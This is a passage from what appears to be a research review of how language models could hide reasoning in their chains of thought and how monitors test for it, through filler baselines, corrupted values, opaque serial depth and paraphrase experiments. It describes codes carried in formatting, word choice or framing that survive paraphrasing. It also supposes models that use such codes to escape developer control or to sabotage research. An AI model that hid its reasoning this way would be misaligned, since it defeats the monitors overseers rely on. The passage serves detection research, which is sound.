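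The baseline accuracy also has to be low enough to improve on. Schulz and colleagues count hidden reasoning as real only if it raises accuracy above the baseline. One of their tasks was to track a single bit through a series of instructions to keep or flip it. Frontier models could nearly solve this without reasoning, so even a working code would have improved accuracy only slightly, and the researchers used a harder task for the comparison.

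A badly chosen prompt can make the baseline too low, which makes the model's traces look more necessary than they are. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of tests on an OpenAI model from September 2026, used an instruction to answer from immediate recall, which helped bring out what the model could do unaided.

### Replacing the trace with filler

In the filler procedure, the experimenter replaces the trace with a row of dots or a counting sequence of similar length. The model keeps the extra forward passes but loses anything that the words conveyed. If a₀ is accuracy with no trace, a_f accuracy with filler and a_t accuracy with the real trace, the gain splits in two:

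$$a_t - a_0 \;=\; (a_f - a_0) \;+\; (a_t - a_f).$$

The first bracket is the gain from having more room to compute, and the second is the gain from the particular tokens. If the accuracies are 30%, 45% and 90%, the extra room accounts for 15 points of the 60-point gain and the tokens for the other 45. The second bracket includes the gain from both what an ordinary reader could follow and anything encoded.

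When Zaman and Srivastava replaced whole traces with three dots, they removed most of the extra room for computation along with the words, so a changed answer could reflect the loss of either. Roger and Greenblatt used a better control in their political experiment. They replaced the coded sentences with random ones from the same list, which kept the length similar.

Strange filler can also lower a model's accuracy by itself. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that DeepSeek V3 was about 10 points less accurate on one task with scrambled sequences than with orderly ones. Part of the second bracket may therefore come from the filler disrupting the model rather than from the loss of useful content.

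### Corrupting one value

The third procedure tests whether the model uses a particular value it has written. Suppose a model has to add 4, 2, 5 and 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 3, and writes the running totals 1, 0, 2, 0. The experimenter changes the second total from 0 to 1, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. A model that relies on the written total will now get 0 and then 1, so its final answer will be 1, whereas a model that works from the original numbers will still answer 0. An answer of 2 would suggest that the change only disrupted the calculation. An answer of 1 is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the written total than a changed answer alone would be.

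A model may also notice the error and correct it, or find the right value elsewhere in the trace. In either case, an unchanged answer is weak evidence about whether the model normally uses that value.

Corrupting an encoded value requires knowing the code. Schulz and colleagues could run this check on hidden values because they had supplied the encoding scheme. A monitor without the code can corrupt only the stated values, but even that is useful in combination with the other procedures. In an ideal case, the results would look like this:

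| How the model gets the answer | At once | With filler | With its trace | After an error in a stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without needing the trace | accurate | accurate | accurate | unchanged |
| By using the extra room | inaccurate | accurate | accurate | unchanged |
| From steps stated in the trace | inaccurate | inaccurate | accurate | follows the error |
| From steps encoded in the trace | inaccurate | inaccurate | accurate | unchanged |

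The last row is suspicious because the model needs the trace but doesn't seem to need anything the trace states. Real traces will often mix several rows, and a model that repeats or corrects its values can produce the last row without any hidden encoding. The next step would be to reword the trace while keeping its meaning.

### Why some tasks force a model to write

For some tasks, we have a theoretical reason to expect the model to need its text. Computer scientists study this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen in sequence, even with unlimited parallel work.

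TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. Each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on, and the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input's length. NC¹ is the class of problems solved by circuits whose gates take only two inputs each, but whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC¹ includes everything in TC⁰, and the standard conjecture is that it also includes harder problems.

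The keep-or-flip task is a parity problem, because the final bit depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. One layer of gates can check whether there was at least one flip, at least two, and so on, and later gates can use the results to compute whether the total is odd. Parity is therefore in TC⁰, so a model can in principle solve the task in parallel without writing the bit down after each instruction.

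Schulz and colleagues also used a shell game with a ball under one of five cups. Some moves rotate cups and others swap two pairs at once, and here the order does matter. Suppose the ball starts in position 2. Rotating the cups from position 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, then swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, leaves the ball in position 4. Doing the swaps first leaves it in position 2. The game is NC¹-complete, so any problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. If a fixed-depth circuit could solve every game, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

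*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains what this means for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer that must answer at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A long enough chain of thought lets it solve problems outside that class, because it can write down the ball's position after each move and start the next pass from there. Even a very large number of dots doesn't take it beyond TC⁰, because dots allow more parallel work but not a longer series of steps.

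These results are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as the input grows without limit, so they don't show that a model must write anything down for a game of ten moves. The moves can be combined in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, so ten moves take four rounds and a thousand take ten. A network with dozens of layers might have room for that, although training may not teach it the method. In ten-move games, the models that Schulz and colleagues tested apparently tracked only the first few moves internally. But GPT-6 Astra made ten look-ups in a row without writing a trace, each depending on the one before, and got every question right. Theory gives a reason to expect a limit, but finding it for a given model requires measuring a baseline.

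### The argument from necessary reasoning

Emmons and colleagues based a safety argument on this kind of necessity in 2025. As Schulz and colleagues report it, it matters less that traces can be unfaithful when a task needs reasoning across many tokens, because the model then has to use the trace for the computation. Brauer and colleagues report that Emmons and colleagues also claim models struggle to evade monitors on such tasks without significant help. On this view, a trace need not be faithful in every respect, as long as a monitor can catch unwanted behaviour from it.

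This argument means a monitor can learn something from what a trace doesn't contain. If a model would need written reasoning to plan a data theft, and its trace contains no such plan, it probably isn't planning one. METR's results with hard clues fit this.

But necessity only shows that the intermediate results must be in the text, not that anyone else can read them. Schulz and colleagues therefore say that anyone using the argument from silence has to rule out essentially one possibility, that reasoning is hidden in text that appears to be about something else.

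Testing whether a model needs its written reasoning helps distinguish encoding from omission. Suppose a model reliably wins long shell games when it writes out its reasoning, but fails when it writes nothing or only filler. If its reasoning never states where the ball is, omission can't explain its success, because the model would lose if its text didn't contain the positions in any form. Either the wording encodes them or the monitor has overlooked another readable method. If the model could win without writing anything, the missing positions would be very little evidence of encoding.

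### Computing over filler

Filler is neither clearly omission nor clearly encoding. Like an extreme lossy summary, it reveals nothing about the intermediate results, but removing it lowers accuracy. The results are in the network's internal numbers at the filler positions, and later passes can use those numbers directly.

Pfau and colleagues showed that this was possible with a small transformer of 34 million parameters. In one task, the model received a list of digit groups and had to determine whether any three added up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because each column adds up to 10. With dots between the question and the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy, while models without dots failed even after five times as much training. In principle, the model can add one pair at each dot, then check in the next layer whether a third group completes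 the sum.

The small models learned to use dots only when their training data included written solutions whose steps could all be done in parallel. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning, didn't teach them to do this. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on standard tests.

That is no longer true of many models. Brauer and colleagues credit Greenblatt with the first evidence from frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rose from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together when given 300 counting tokens. Brauer and colleagues then tested open models on small systems of equations, such as "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" These models had no special training in using filler, though their prompts included a few worked examples that contained it. The tests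 of GPT-6 Astra used competition mathematics and up to 1,000 counting tokens, and the gain was largest at 500.

| Model and task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2, equations | 18% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5, equations | 31% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5, equations, writing its own counting sequence | 29% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra, competition mathematics | 77% | about 89% |

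The row in which Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself is the most relevant to traces, because a monitor reads what a model writes. The figures in that row cover only the 71% of attempts in which the model produced the requested filler.

Gains from filler tokens vary by task. Astra gained about 4 points on graduate-level science questions but lost 14 points on a test of strategic reasoning with ten filler tokens. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on a letter puzzle and nothing on addition. A small average gain can also combine larger changes in both directions. On problems that required adding two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3 rose only from 21% to 24%, although filler turned about 9% of its answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned some right answers wrong.

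Two further results from Brauer and colleagues suggest that the models compute at the filler positions. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as expected, since the model can't work on a question it hasn't seen. The researchers also took pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to different recalled facts, and copied the internal numbers at the dots from the first question into the second. On average, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The copying replaced the second question's answer outright in only 13% of cases, so the dots influence the result but don't fully control it. In a separate analysis, the researchers could often read the intermediate results from those internal numbers.

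A model may also be able to use the forward passes that produce ordinary prose to work out steps unrelated to what the prose says. The no-trace baseline underestimates what a model can leave out, because a model writing several hundred words on something else gets several hundred extra passes. When a monitor judges a missing step, accuracy with filler of the same length is the fairer comparison. For Astra in competition mathematics, that accuracy is about 89%, compared with 77% with no trace.

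### Opaque serial depth

Before training a model, a developer may want to know how much it could do without readable text. The number of layers gives a rough idea, but researchers don't agree on what counts as a layer in unusual designs. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes using circuit depth instead. Its measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a system can do between one readable step and the next.

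Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, make the definition more specific. They represent the system as a circuit in which each gate turns two 32-bit values into one, and mark the places where it produces readable text. An opaque path passes through none of those places. The system has depth at most D if some circuit with no more than 10²⁶ gates computes the same function and has no opaque path longer than D. The size limit is needed because a huge look-up table could compute almost anything at low depth.

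Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. The developer must not have added new symbols without a human meaning, or changed the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, internal vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right).$$

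The logarithms appear because a circuit can add n numbers in pairs, in about log₂ n rounds. A model with 60 layers, d = 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the context adds only 60 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers adds 4,920.

Each written token resets the count, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has the same opaque serial depth as one that writes none. The count doesn't reset in a latent-reasoning model, which feeds its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into text. With 1,000 such steps, the example model would have a depth of 4.92 million. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops.

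Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open models and that no open reasoning model exceeds a depth of 17,000. They note press reports that Astra may be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, and that this may be one reason its traces are harder to monitor, though they say the cause is unclear.

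The measure bounds the serial reasoning a network could do without writing it down, and a model may use only a small part of that capacity. By design, it also doesn't account for whether the text is legible in practice. Tokens that drifted into gibberish during training would still count as readable, as would a code hidden in the choice between bulleted and numbered lists. A low opaque serial depth therefore limits how much serial reasoning a model can leave out of its text, but not what it can encode there.

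### What raises the baseline

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without a written trace improves with some changes in architecture and when the base model (the model before any training on particular tasks) has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts the next token better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without a trace.

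Lower perplexity is a central aim of model development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log perplexities on its main evaluation data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability models gave the correct next token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Developers would be reluctant to give up this progress to keep traces informative, and OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

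Astra's testers roughly estimated that, without a trace, it completes half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is shaky because Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the testers had to add ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assume it would score zero on them. Without those, the estimate for short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours instead of 19 minutes. Performance also varied widely between tasks. Astra solved 78% of chess puzzles but only 31% of sudokus, so a monitor needs a baseline for the kind of task it is checking.

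A higher baseline makes omission easier, because the model can drop more steps from its text without losing accuracy. It also reduces the need for encoding, since the model gains nothing by encoding a result it can easily work out again. OpenAI said in Astra's system card that it had seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary text, and inferred that the risk of evading monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But more tasks fall into that group as the baseline rises.

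The same trace can therefore need a different explanation in a newer model. Suppose the warehouse model names the right site 95% of the time with its full trace. The experimenter replaces the trace with a plain statement of the region, north or south, plus filler to match its length, and accuracy falls to 50%. Something in the full trace besides the stated region was helping the model, so the list style would be worth investigating. If a newer model scores 95% in both conditions, it can work out coast or inland without help from the text, and a code isn't needed to explain its accuracy.

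## Rewriting the trace to see whether wording matters

A paraphrase test is a direct way to look for a code in a trace's wording. The experimenter rewrites the trace, keeping its meaning but changing its surface form, then measures whether the model's performance falls. If the trace is only a lossy summary, performance should hold up, because the model gets nothing from the exact words. If the wording or layout holds an intermediate result, rewriting should destroy that result, and answers that depend on it should get worse.

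Suppose a second model, the paraphraser, rewrites the warehouse traces and chooses bullets or numbers at random, with equal odds. This causes errors only with trace B, where the model mistakes the new list style for its own record and names the wrong warehouse half the time.

How much of the code remains depends on the new surface form, S′. A paraphraser that sees only the prompt and the trace can leave I(C;S′|X,M) anywhere from zero to its original value, but can't raise it further. If it chooses the style of every list by coin toss, no information remains. If it switches each list's style with probability 1/4, about 0.19 bits remain. If it turns every bulleted list into a numbered one and vice versa, the full bit remains and only the rule for decoding it changes.

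The effect of such a consistent swap depends on which model reads the new text. If the experimenter pastes it back while the original model is working, the model reads "coast" as "inland" and gets every answer wrong. If the experimenter trains a new model on the swapped traces, that model can learn the reversed rule, and its accuracy won't fall. Researchers have used both versions of the test, which have different weaknesses.

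### An early test with little to find

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a language model reword the beginning of each trace, then let the tested model finish the reasoning and answer. They did not reword the end because the last sentences nearly always name the answer, and a model that reads the answer will repeat it. The paraphraser never saw the question, so it was unlikely to improve the reasoning by solving the problem itself.

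Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all the question sets, no matter how much of the trace the paraphraser reworded. The researchers concluded that the benefit of reasoning was unlikely to come from anything encoded in the phrasing.

However, writing a trace helped little or not at all on most of these question sets. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra word problems, but on the other seven sets the change ranged from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4. Even if a code produced the whole gain on one of those sets, removing it by rewording would have lowered accuracy only slightly. The traces were also short, averaging four sentences, and the model wrote the remaining sentences itself after the rewording. The algebra result is decent evidence about that model, but weak evidence about models that write thousands of words.

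### How much a paraphraser lets through

Testing whether paraphrasing removes a code requires text that contains one, so Roger and Greenblatt studied text in which they knew something was hidden. Their model with the 18 coded opening sentences agreed with the user's politics 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that answered directly, so a code of about 4 bits raised agreement by 26 percentage points. But training models to reason in code was difficult, so Roger and Greenblatt used hidden messages instead to measure how well paraphrasing works as a defence.

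In each trial, a program made a model hide a random string of bits in its answer to a question. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were still good. The encoding programs could run long computations and share a scheme with the decoder in advance, which a model reasoning by itself might not manage. A paraphraser that could defeat these programs should also defeat weaker codes that a model invented.

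Their estimate assumes that the decoder recovers an n-bit message perfectly in a fraction f of cases, and otherwise gets a random wrong message with no sign that it is wrong. The information that gets through is then

$$C_{\text{bits}} \;=\; n - h(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1),$$

where h(f) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the decoder succeeded, and the last term covers the uncertainty about which other message was sent if it didn't.

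One scheme used 16 different introductions, so n = 4. If the decoder identified the right introduction half the time, about 1.05 bits would get through. If it guessed at random, it would be right one time in sixteen, and the formula would give zero.

Paraphrasing almost always brought the hidden content below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This limit applies to the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt built, including two methods of watermarking text. It assumes that the paraphraser knows the question, keeps only what is relevant to it, and is used alongside a check that penalises abnormal text.

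Some hidden messages are hard to remove by paraphrasing. One scheme hid 30 bits in a made-up acronym, which a paraphraser might mistake for a real term and copy. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each detect an n-bit message with probability q, independently. The message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the average is about nq(1 − q) bits. With n = 30 and q = 0.5, that is 7.5 bits, even though the paraphraser is as likely as the decoder to detect the message. Penalising suspicious answers made this scheme much less useful, but a version that replaced its suspicious answers with innocent ones still got 2 bits through on average.

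Roger and Greenblatt considered 3 bits per kilobyte too little for useful encoded reasoning. That is plausible for long calculations. In the shell game with five cups, each position takes about 2.3 bits, so ten positions would need nearly 8 kilobytes of text, or roughly 1,300 words. But a single decision, such as the choice between coast and inland, takes only one bit, which would fit in about 55 words at the same rate.

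### Training a model on reworded traces

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment by Fabien Roger that tested for encoding in a reasoning model's ordinary work. Roger took 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached correct answers to math problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to write traces like the originals, and another to write traces like the paraphrases. At test time, each copy wrote all of its own reasoning, without a paraphraser.

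Anwar and colleagues explain that this comparison assumes the model learned its code during reinforcement learning, so the base model doesn't already have it. A copy trained on the original traces can then learn the code, while a copy trained on paraphrases can't, as long as the paraphraser has removed it. If the code matters, the second copy should be less accurate.

On 1,500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions, the two copies were almost equally accurate. Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They did much worse overall, but the choice of training traces again made little difference.

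Paraphrasing the traces in separate chunks gave slightly lower accuracy. Working in chunks makes the style less consistent, which should break more of any code but also makes the text harder to imitate. In the main comparison, Roger discarded pairs if the paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, which removed about a tenth of them, but didn't do this for the chunks. The drop could therefore come from a damaged code, the uneven style or the unfiltered data.

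In an experiment with one of the weaker base models, Roger also deleted words from the traces at random. Losing 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and losing 20% reduced it much more. Whether the words came from original or paraphrased traces made no significant difference. Deleting words would damage a fragile code, but it also damages ordinary sentences, so the fall in accuracy isn't evidence for either.

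Accuracy was poor in two further baselines, one that trained the model on empty traces and one that trained it to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The model therefore needed the content of the traces, and paraphrases preserved nearly all of what it needed.

### How large a code the test could miss

Roger put a rough limit on how much encoded reasoning could have escaped this test. Let E be the accuracy, in percentage points, that the model owes to encoding, and let s be the share of links between wording and hidden content that the paraphraser breaks. If accuracy falls in proportion, the gap between the two copies is G = sE, so

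$$E \;=\; \frac{G}{s} \;\le\; 5G \quad\text{if } s \ge 0.2.$$

Roger read the paraphrases and judged that they had broken at least 20% of the links, so encoding could contribute at most five times the gap. That limit came to about 7 points, which implies a gap of roughly 1.4. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so encoding could account for only a small part of the benefit. Roger said that a gap of about 5 points in a future model would be very worrying. By the same formula, encoding could then account for up to 25 points, or about half the benefit.

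The main objection is that a consistent paraphraser may translate a code instead of breaking it. If the original model wrote an equation after every numbered list, and the paraphraser turned all numbered lists into bulleted ones, the new model could learn to write an equation after every bulleted list. Both copies would then have a working code, and G would be close to zero whatever the size of E.

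Roger had tried to prevent this in two ways. The paraphraser followed rules that standardised the text, and it chose its words with some randomness. A list's style no longer carries any information if the paraphraser makes every list bulleted or picks the style at random. Roger's examples show both kinds of change, but we can't tell from examples what share of an unknown code these changes would break.

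The assumption of proportional loss is also doubtful. A code could repeat each bit five times, so that breaking one copy in five would lose no information. Roger acknowledged that reasoning may have diminishing returns, so a small amount of visible reasoning could account for most of the 50 points even if the model also did a lot of reasoning in code. In that case, a small loss of accuracy would not mean that only a small part of the reasoning was hidden.

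It is also possible that neither copy learned the code. Anwar and colleagues point out that 10,000 examples might be too few to teach a base model a scheme that the original model developed over a long course of reinforcement learning. Both copies would then rely on the readable steps alone and perform equally well. Roger also suggested that encoding might help a model discover good methods during training, and that paraphrased traces could then pass those methods on in plain words.

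Even with these objections, the experiment is good evidence against the idea that models would naturally switch to a dense private code because English is inefficient. If most of the benefit had depended on fragile details of wording, training on paraphrases would probably have lowered scores by much more than a point or two. The experiment is weaker evidence against a code that is used only a little or that survives paraphrasing, and it tells us less about tasks where a model has more reason to hide its reasoning than in competition mathematics.

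### Mild and aggressive paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues planted six codes of their own to find out how much of a code a paraphraser removes. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and, as a separate task, to decide from a summary alone whether to accept the applicant. By design, the right decision depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which the summary never stated. Judging by the finances alone gave the right decision only about 70% of the time.

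Each code marked the applicant's nationality in a different feature of the summary, and the model made the right decision every time with every code. The researchers then had the summaries paraphrased in two ways. For the mild version, they adapted Roger's instructions and asked the paraphraser to keep every detail and standardise the style. For the aggressive version, they told it to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while keeping the meaning.

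| What differed between English and Welsh applicants | Accuracy after mild paraphrase | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or sceptical memo with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

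These figures allow a rough check on Roger's 20%. If 50% accuracy means that the code is gone, the mild paraphraser removed all of the code in active and passive sentences, about a third of that in "employment" and "job", 8% of that in lists, and none of that in headings. The average is 35%, but if a model used only list style, the paraphraser would remove well under 20% of its code. Roger's paraphraser was a different model working on mathematics, so it may have removed more or less.

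The results are more consistent with the limit of 3 bits per kilobyte than they might appear, because a list style that a decoder reads correctly 96% of the time carries only about 0.76 bits per summary. Paraphrasing can therefore keep hidden information very low and still leave the one bit that determines whether a loan is approved.

The 38% for "employment" and "job" is below the 50% or so that guessing would give. If the two nationalities were about equally common, the aggressive paraphraser must have tended to swap the words instead of choosing between them at random. Reversing every decision would give the right answer 62% of the time. This looks like the translation problem in practice, and a new model trained on these paraphrases might learn the reversed code.

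Anwar and colleagues planted their codes by direct training, and each code used a single feature. Codes that develop by themselves during reinforcement learning might be less regular and easier to disrupt. The experiment shows that a paraphraser can miss even very simple codes, but not how often it would miss one that developed by itself.

### Accuracy can fall without a code

Stronger paraphrasing is more likely to change the content along with the wording. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 summaries for each code with their paraphrases. The mild version preserved the content in 97% of cases overall, and the aggressive version in 84%. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, overstating them twelvefold. Another turned 12 years of employment into "a decade and a half", and others replaced exact figures with vague descriptions.

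To measure how much this damage lowers accuracy, the researchers trained another model on 1,500 ordinary summaries that contained no code and tested it on 2,000 more. Its accuracy fell from 69% to 66% after aggressive paraphrasing. It correctly accepted slightly more applicants than before, but the share of rejections it got right dropped from 67% to 59% because vague wording removed some of the unfavorable information. This 3-point fall, with no code present, is about twice the gap that Roger's limit is based on.

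Paraphrasing can damage mathematics traces in the same way. In one of Roger's examples, the original trace correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330 degrees is −2, then double-checks. The paraphrase adds a claim that the answer "is wrong" before the check. Overall accuracy held up surprisingly well in models trained on such text, but the example shows that paraphrases preserve meaning only approximately.

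Changes in style can also cause false alarms. If a paraphraser rewrites each paragraph while the model is still working, it should remove hidden information before the model can use it. But the model then has to continue from text unlike what it would normally write. In exploratory runs, Roger found that asking Claude to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, cut accuracy by 7 points. A fair test would therefore compare paraphrased blocks with unparaphrased blocks rather than with an undisturbed trace.

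von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, studied this kind of interruption in nine open reasoning models. They chose problems that all the models could solve, stopped each trace partway, and had another model rewrite everything up to that point. The original model then completed the trace eight times. The researchers also tried other changes, such as inserting random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia passage or a false mathematical fact.

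The models usually recovered from all of these changes, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the others, including adding false statements. This happened even though the researchers had compared 100 paraphrases with their originals to check that the meaning was the same.

The proposed explanation is that paraphrasing removes doubt. In normal traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases like "wait" or "let me check". Only about 7% did in the paraphrased text, and the share stayed near 8% when the models continued from it. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces, about 60% shorter in three cases, which left fewer chances to catch a mistake. A false statement had the opposite effect, since it often made the model stop and correct it.

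The researchers then added the word "Wait" after the paraphrased text. On logic problems, this raised the share that a model solved in most of its attempts by about 3 percentage points when the interruption came early, but by only 0.2 points when it came near the end. This gain supports their explanation, but it's too small to show that the loss of doubt accounts for the whole effect.

Rewording "wait" in a trace can change the model's answer, which appears to meet the causal condition for encoded reasoning, that the output varies with surface form when the meaning stays fixed. But "wait" needn't record any intermediate result. It prompts the model to check its work, as it would prompt a person reading aloud. A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing therefore shows that something about the text mattered, but the experimenter still has to find out whether the text carried a hidden result.

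### Information carried by the meaning

The last two rows of the loan table show a limit that better paraphrasing can't overcome. When the model marked Welsh applicants by describing their education and work unfavourably, both paraphrasers left the code fully intact. A paraphrase has to preserve meaning, so it couldn't turn an unfavourable description into a favourable one.

Anyone can see that such a summary is gloomy, but an ordinary reader doesn't know that gloom stands for "Welsh". The split between meaning M and surface form S fails here because the information is in M, which everyone is supposed to be able to understand, yet only someone with the key can connect it to the hidden result. These cases fall outside the strict definition of encoded reasoning, which concerns wording and formatting, but they pose much the same problem for a monitor.

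In the warehouse example, the model could encode its choice of site in the order of its arguments, discussing transport first if it had settled on the coast and rent first if it had settled on an inland site. A careful paraphraser would keep that order, so the information would survive. A model has less freedom in mathematics than in a loan summary, but Anwar and colleagues note that the method it tries first could still carry information.

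*Conceptual Steganography* (2026) tested a code that stores bits in high-level patterns of reasoning instead of particular words. The patterns survived paraphrasing better than a comparable code that used keywords, and the altered traces mostly led to the same answers as normal ones. This shows that useful reasoning can contain a hidden message, but it is weaker evidence that a model could do a hidden calculation the same way.

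Removing the traces altogether would close this route, but it would also greatly reduce accuracy. *Conceptual Steganography* found that the accuracy of three reasoning models fell without a trace by 20 to 33 points on graduate-level science questions and by 28 to 43 points on mathematics problems.

A paraphraser can also fail to remove a hidden message because it can't produce an equally good alternative. Roger and Greenblatt's example is a large prime number in a cryptographic program. Even if the number looks suspicious, the paraphraser may be unable to generate another. In computer code, the order of two function calls could be a signal, but the paraphraser may be unable to tell whether swapping them is safe. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices, for instance by requiring primes from a standard library. This would narrow the options, but a message could still be encoded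 in the choice between two ordinary arguments.

### Paraphrasing at every step

A stricter approach requires a model to keep working properly while a paraphraser rewrites its reasoning after every step or every few steps. Sheffield and colleagues call this paraphrase invariance. They considered making it part of their definition of a readable step but decided against it because a developer can't check it before training and current models may not satisfy a strong form of it.

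Their ideal paraphraser would change more than the wording. If a trace contained a 20-digit number with no clear connection to the rest of the text, the paraphraser could replace it with a different random number, so that only information a person could understand would reach the next step. If behaviour and accuracy stayed the same, the model probably wouldn't be depending on anything unreadable.

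How often the paraphraser rewrites the trace matters. If it waited until the end of a shell game, the model could track the ball through all ten moves in code, then write in plain English that the ball was under the fourth cup. The paraphraser would remove the coded positions only after the model had used them, and the answer would remain. If it rewrote the trace after every move, the model would have to rely on positions that had survived paraphrasing.

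But frequent rewriting adds expense and delay. A model normally stores the internal numbers from earlier passes for reuse, and every change to the text makes some of them unusable. Roger and Greenblatt estimated in 2023 that paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo would add only 5% to the price but about 50% to the waiting time. Sheffield and colleagues expect developers to reserve the method for special cases, such as security work. They also recommend keeping the original text, because a paraphraser might delete true information that the model included but didn't need for its reasoning.

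A weak paraphraser may misunderstand the text or miss a code, while a copy of the model under suspicion might recognise the code and preserve it. Roger's experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a compromise, because the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku often didn't paraphrase long texts at all. Anwar and colleagues have trained a paraphraser to expose hidden content instead of deleting it.

Developers could train a model to cope with constant paraphrasing. This would reduce the false alarms caused by unfamiliar style, but it would also reward any code that survived the paraphraser. Sheffield and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a separate small model encodes arbitrary data in the meaning of sentences, so that the data can still be decoded after rewording. The system would pass every paraphrase test, even though its text would have nothing to do with its reasoning.

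They think a model is unlikely to stumble on a sophisticated second meaning for all of English, in which "good" means "bad" and so on. That seems right for general reasoning, but the loan codes required only one such association, and one may be enough when a decision has two possible outcomes.

Paraphrase invariance on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence about rare behaviour, because a model could reason openly on almost every task and use a code only when it had a chance to copy itself out of the developer's control. Sheffield and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting sabotage that a model has to repeat many times, such as subtly spoiling a large number of research papers. A developer could run some of the tasks both with and without paraphrasing and look for substantial differences in the results.

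### What developers have reported

Anthropic included a test like Roger's in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026. Anwar and colleagues wrote in April that no other leading developer had publicly reported an evaluation to rule out encoded reasoning.

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reports another such comparison. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the base model performed about as well after training on paraphrased traces as after training on the originals. They take this as a sign that current models can cope with some kinds of paraphrasing if they are also trained. The comparison doesn't test paraphrase invariance, because no one rewrote the model's reasoning while it was working.

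Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model lists opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to risk. OpenAI's September system card for Astra also discusses concealed reasoning.

Anthropic's results make a large, fragile code unlikely in the tasks it tested, for the same reasons as Roger's original experiment. Such results would be more informative if the developer first planted a few known codes in its traces, as Anwar and colleagues did with the loan summaries, and reported how many its paraphraser removed. If it removed nearly all of them, a result of "no difference" would be good evidence against a hidden code. The result would be weak evidence if the paraphraser left headings and lists unchanged, because they could still carry a code.

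## Comparing readers and examining the model's internal states

An experimenter can test for encoded reasoning by giving the same trace to the model that wrote it and to another model of similar ability, then asking both the same question. If the model that wrote the trace extracts much more information from it than the other model does, the trace probably contains something that only its author can read. Unlike a paraphrase test, which gives the same model a rewritten trace, this method leaves the text unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on whether a rewrite preserved the meaning or removed the code.

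### What a limited reader can extract

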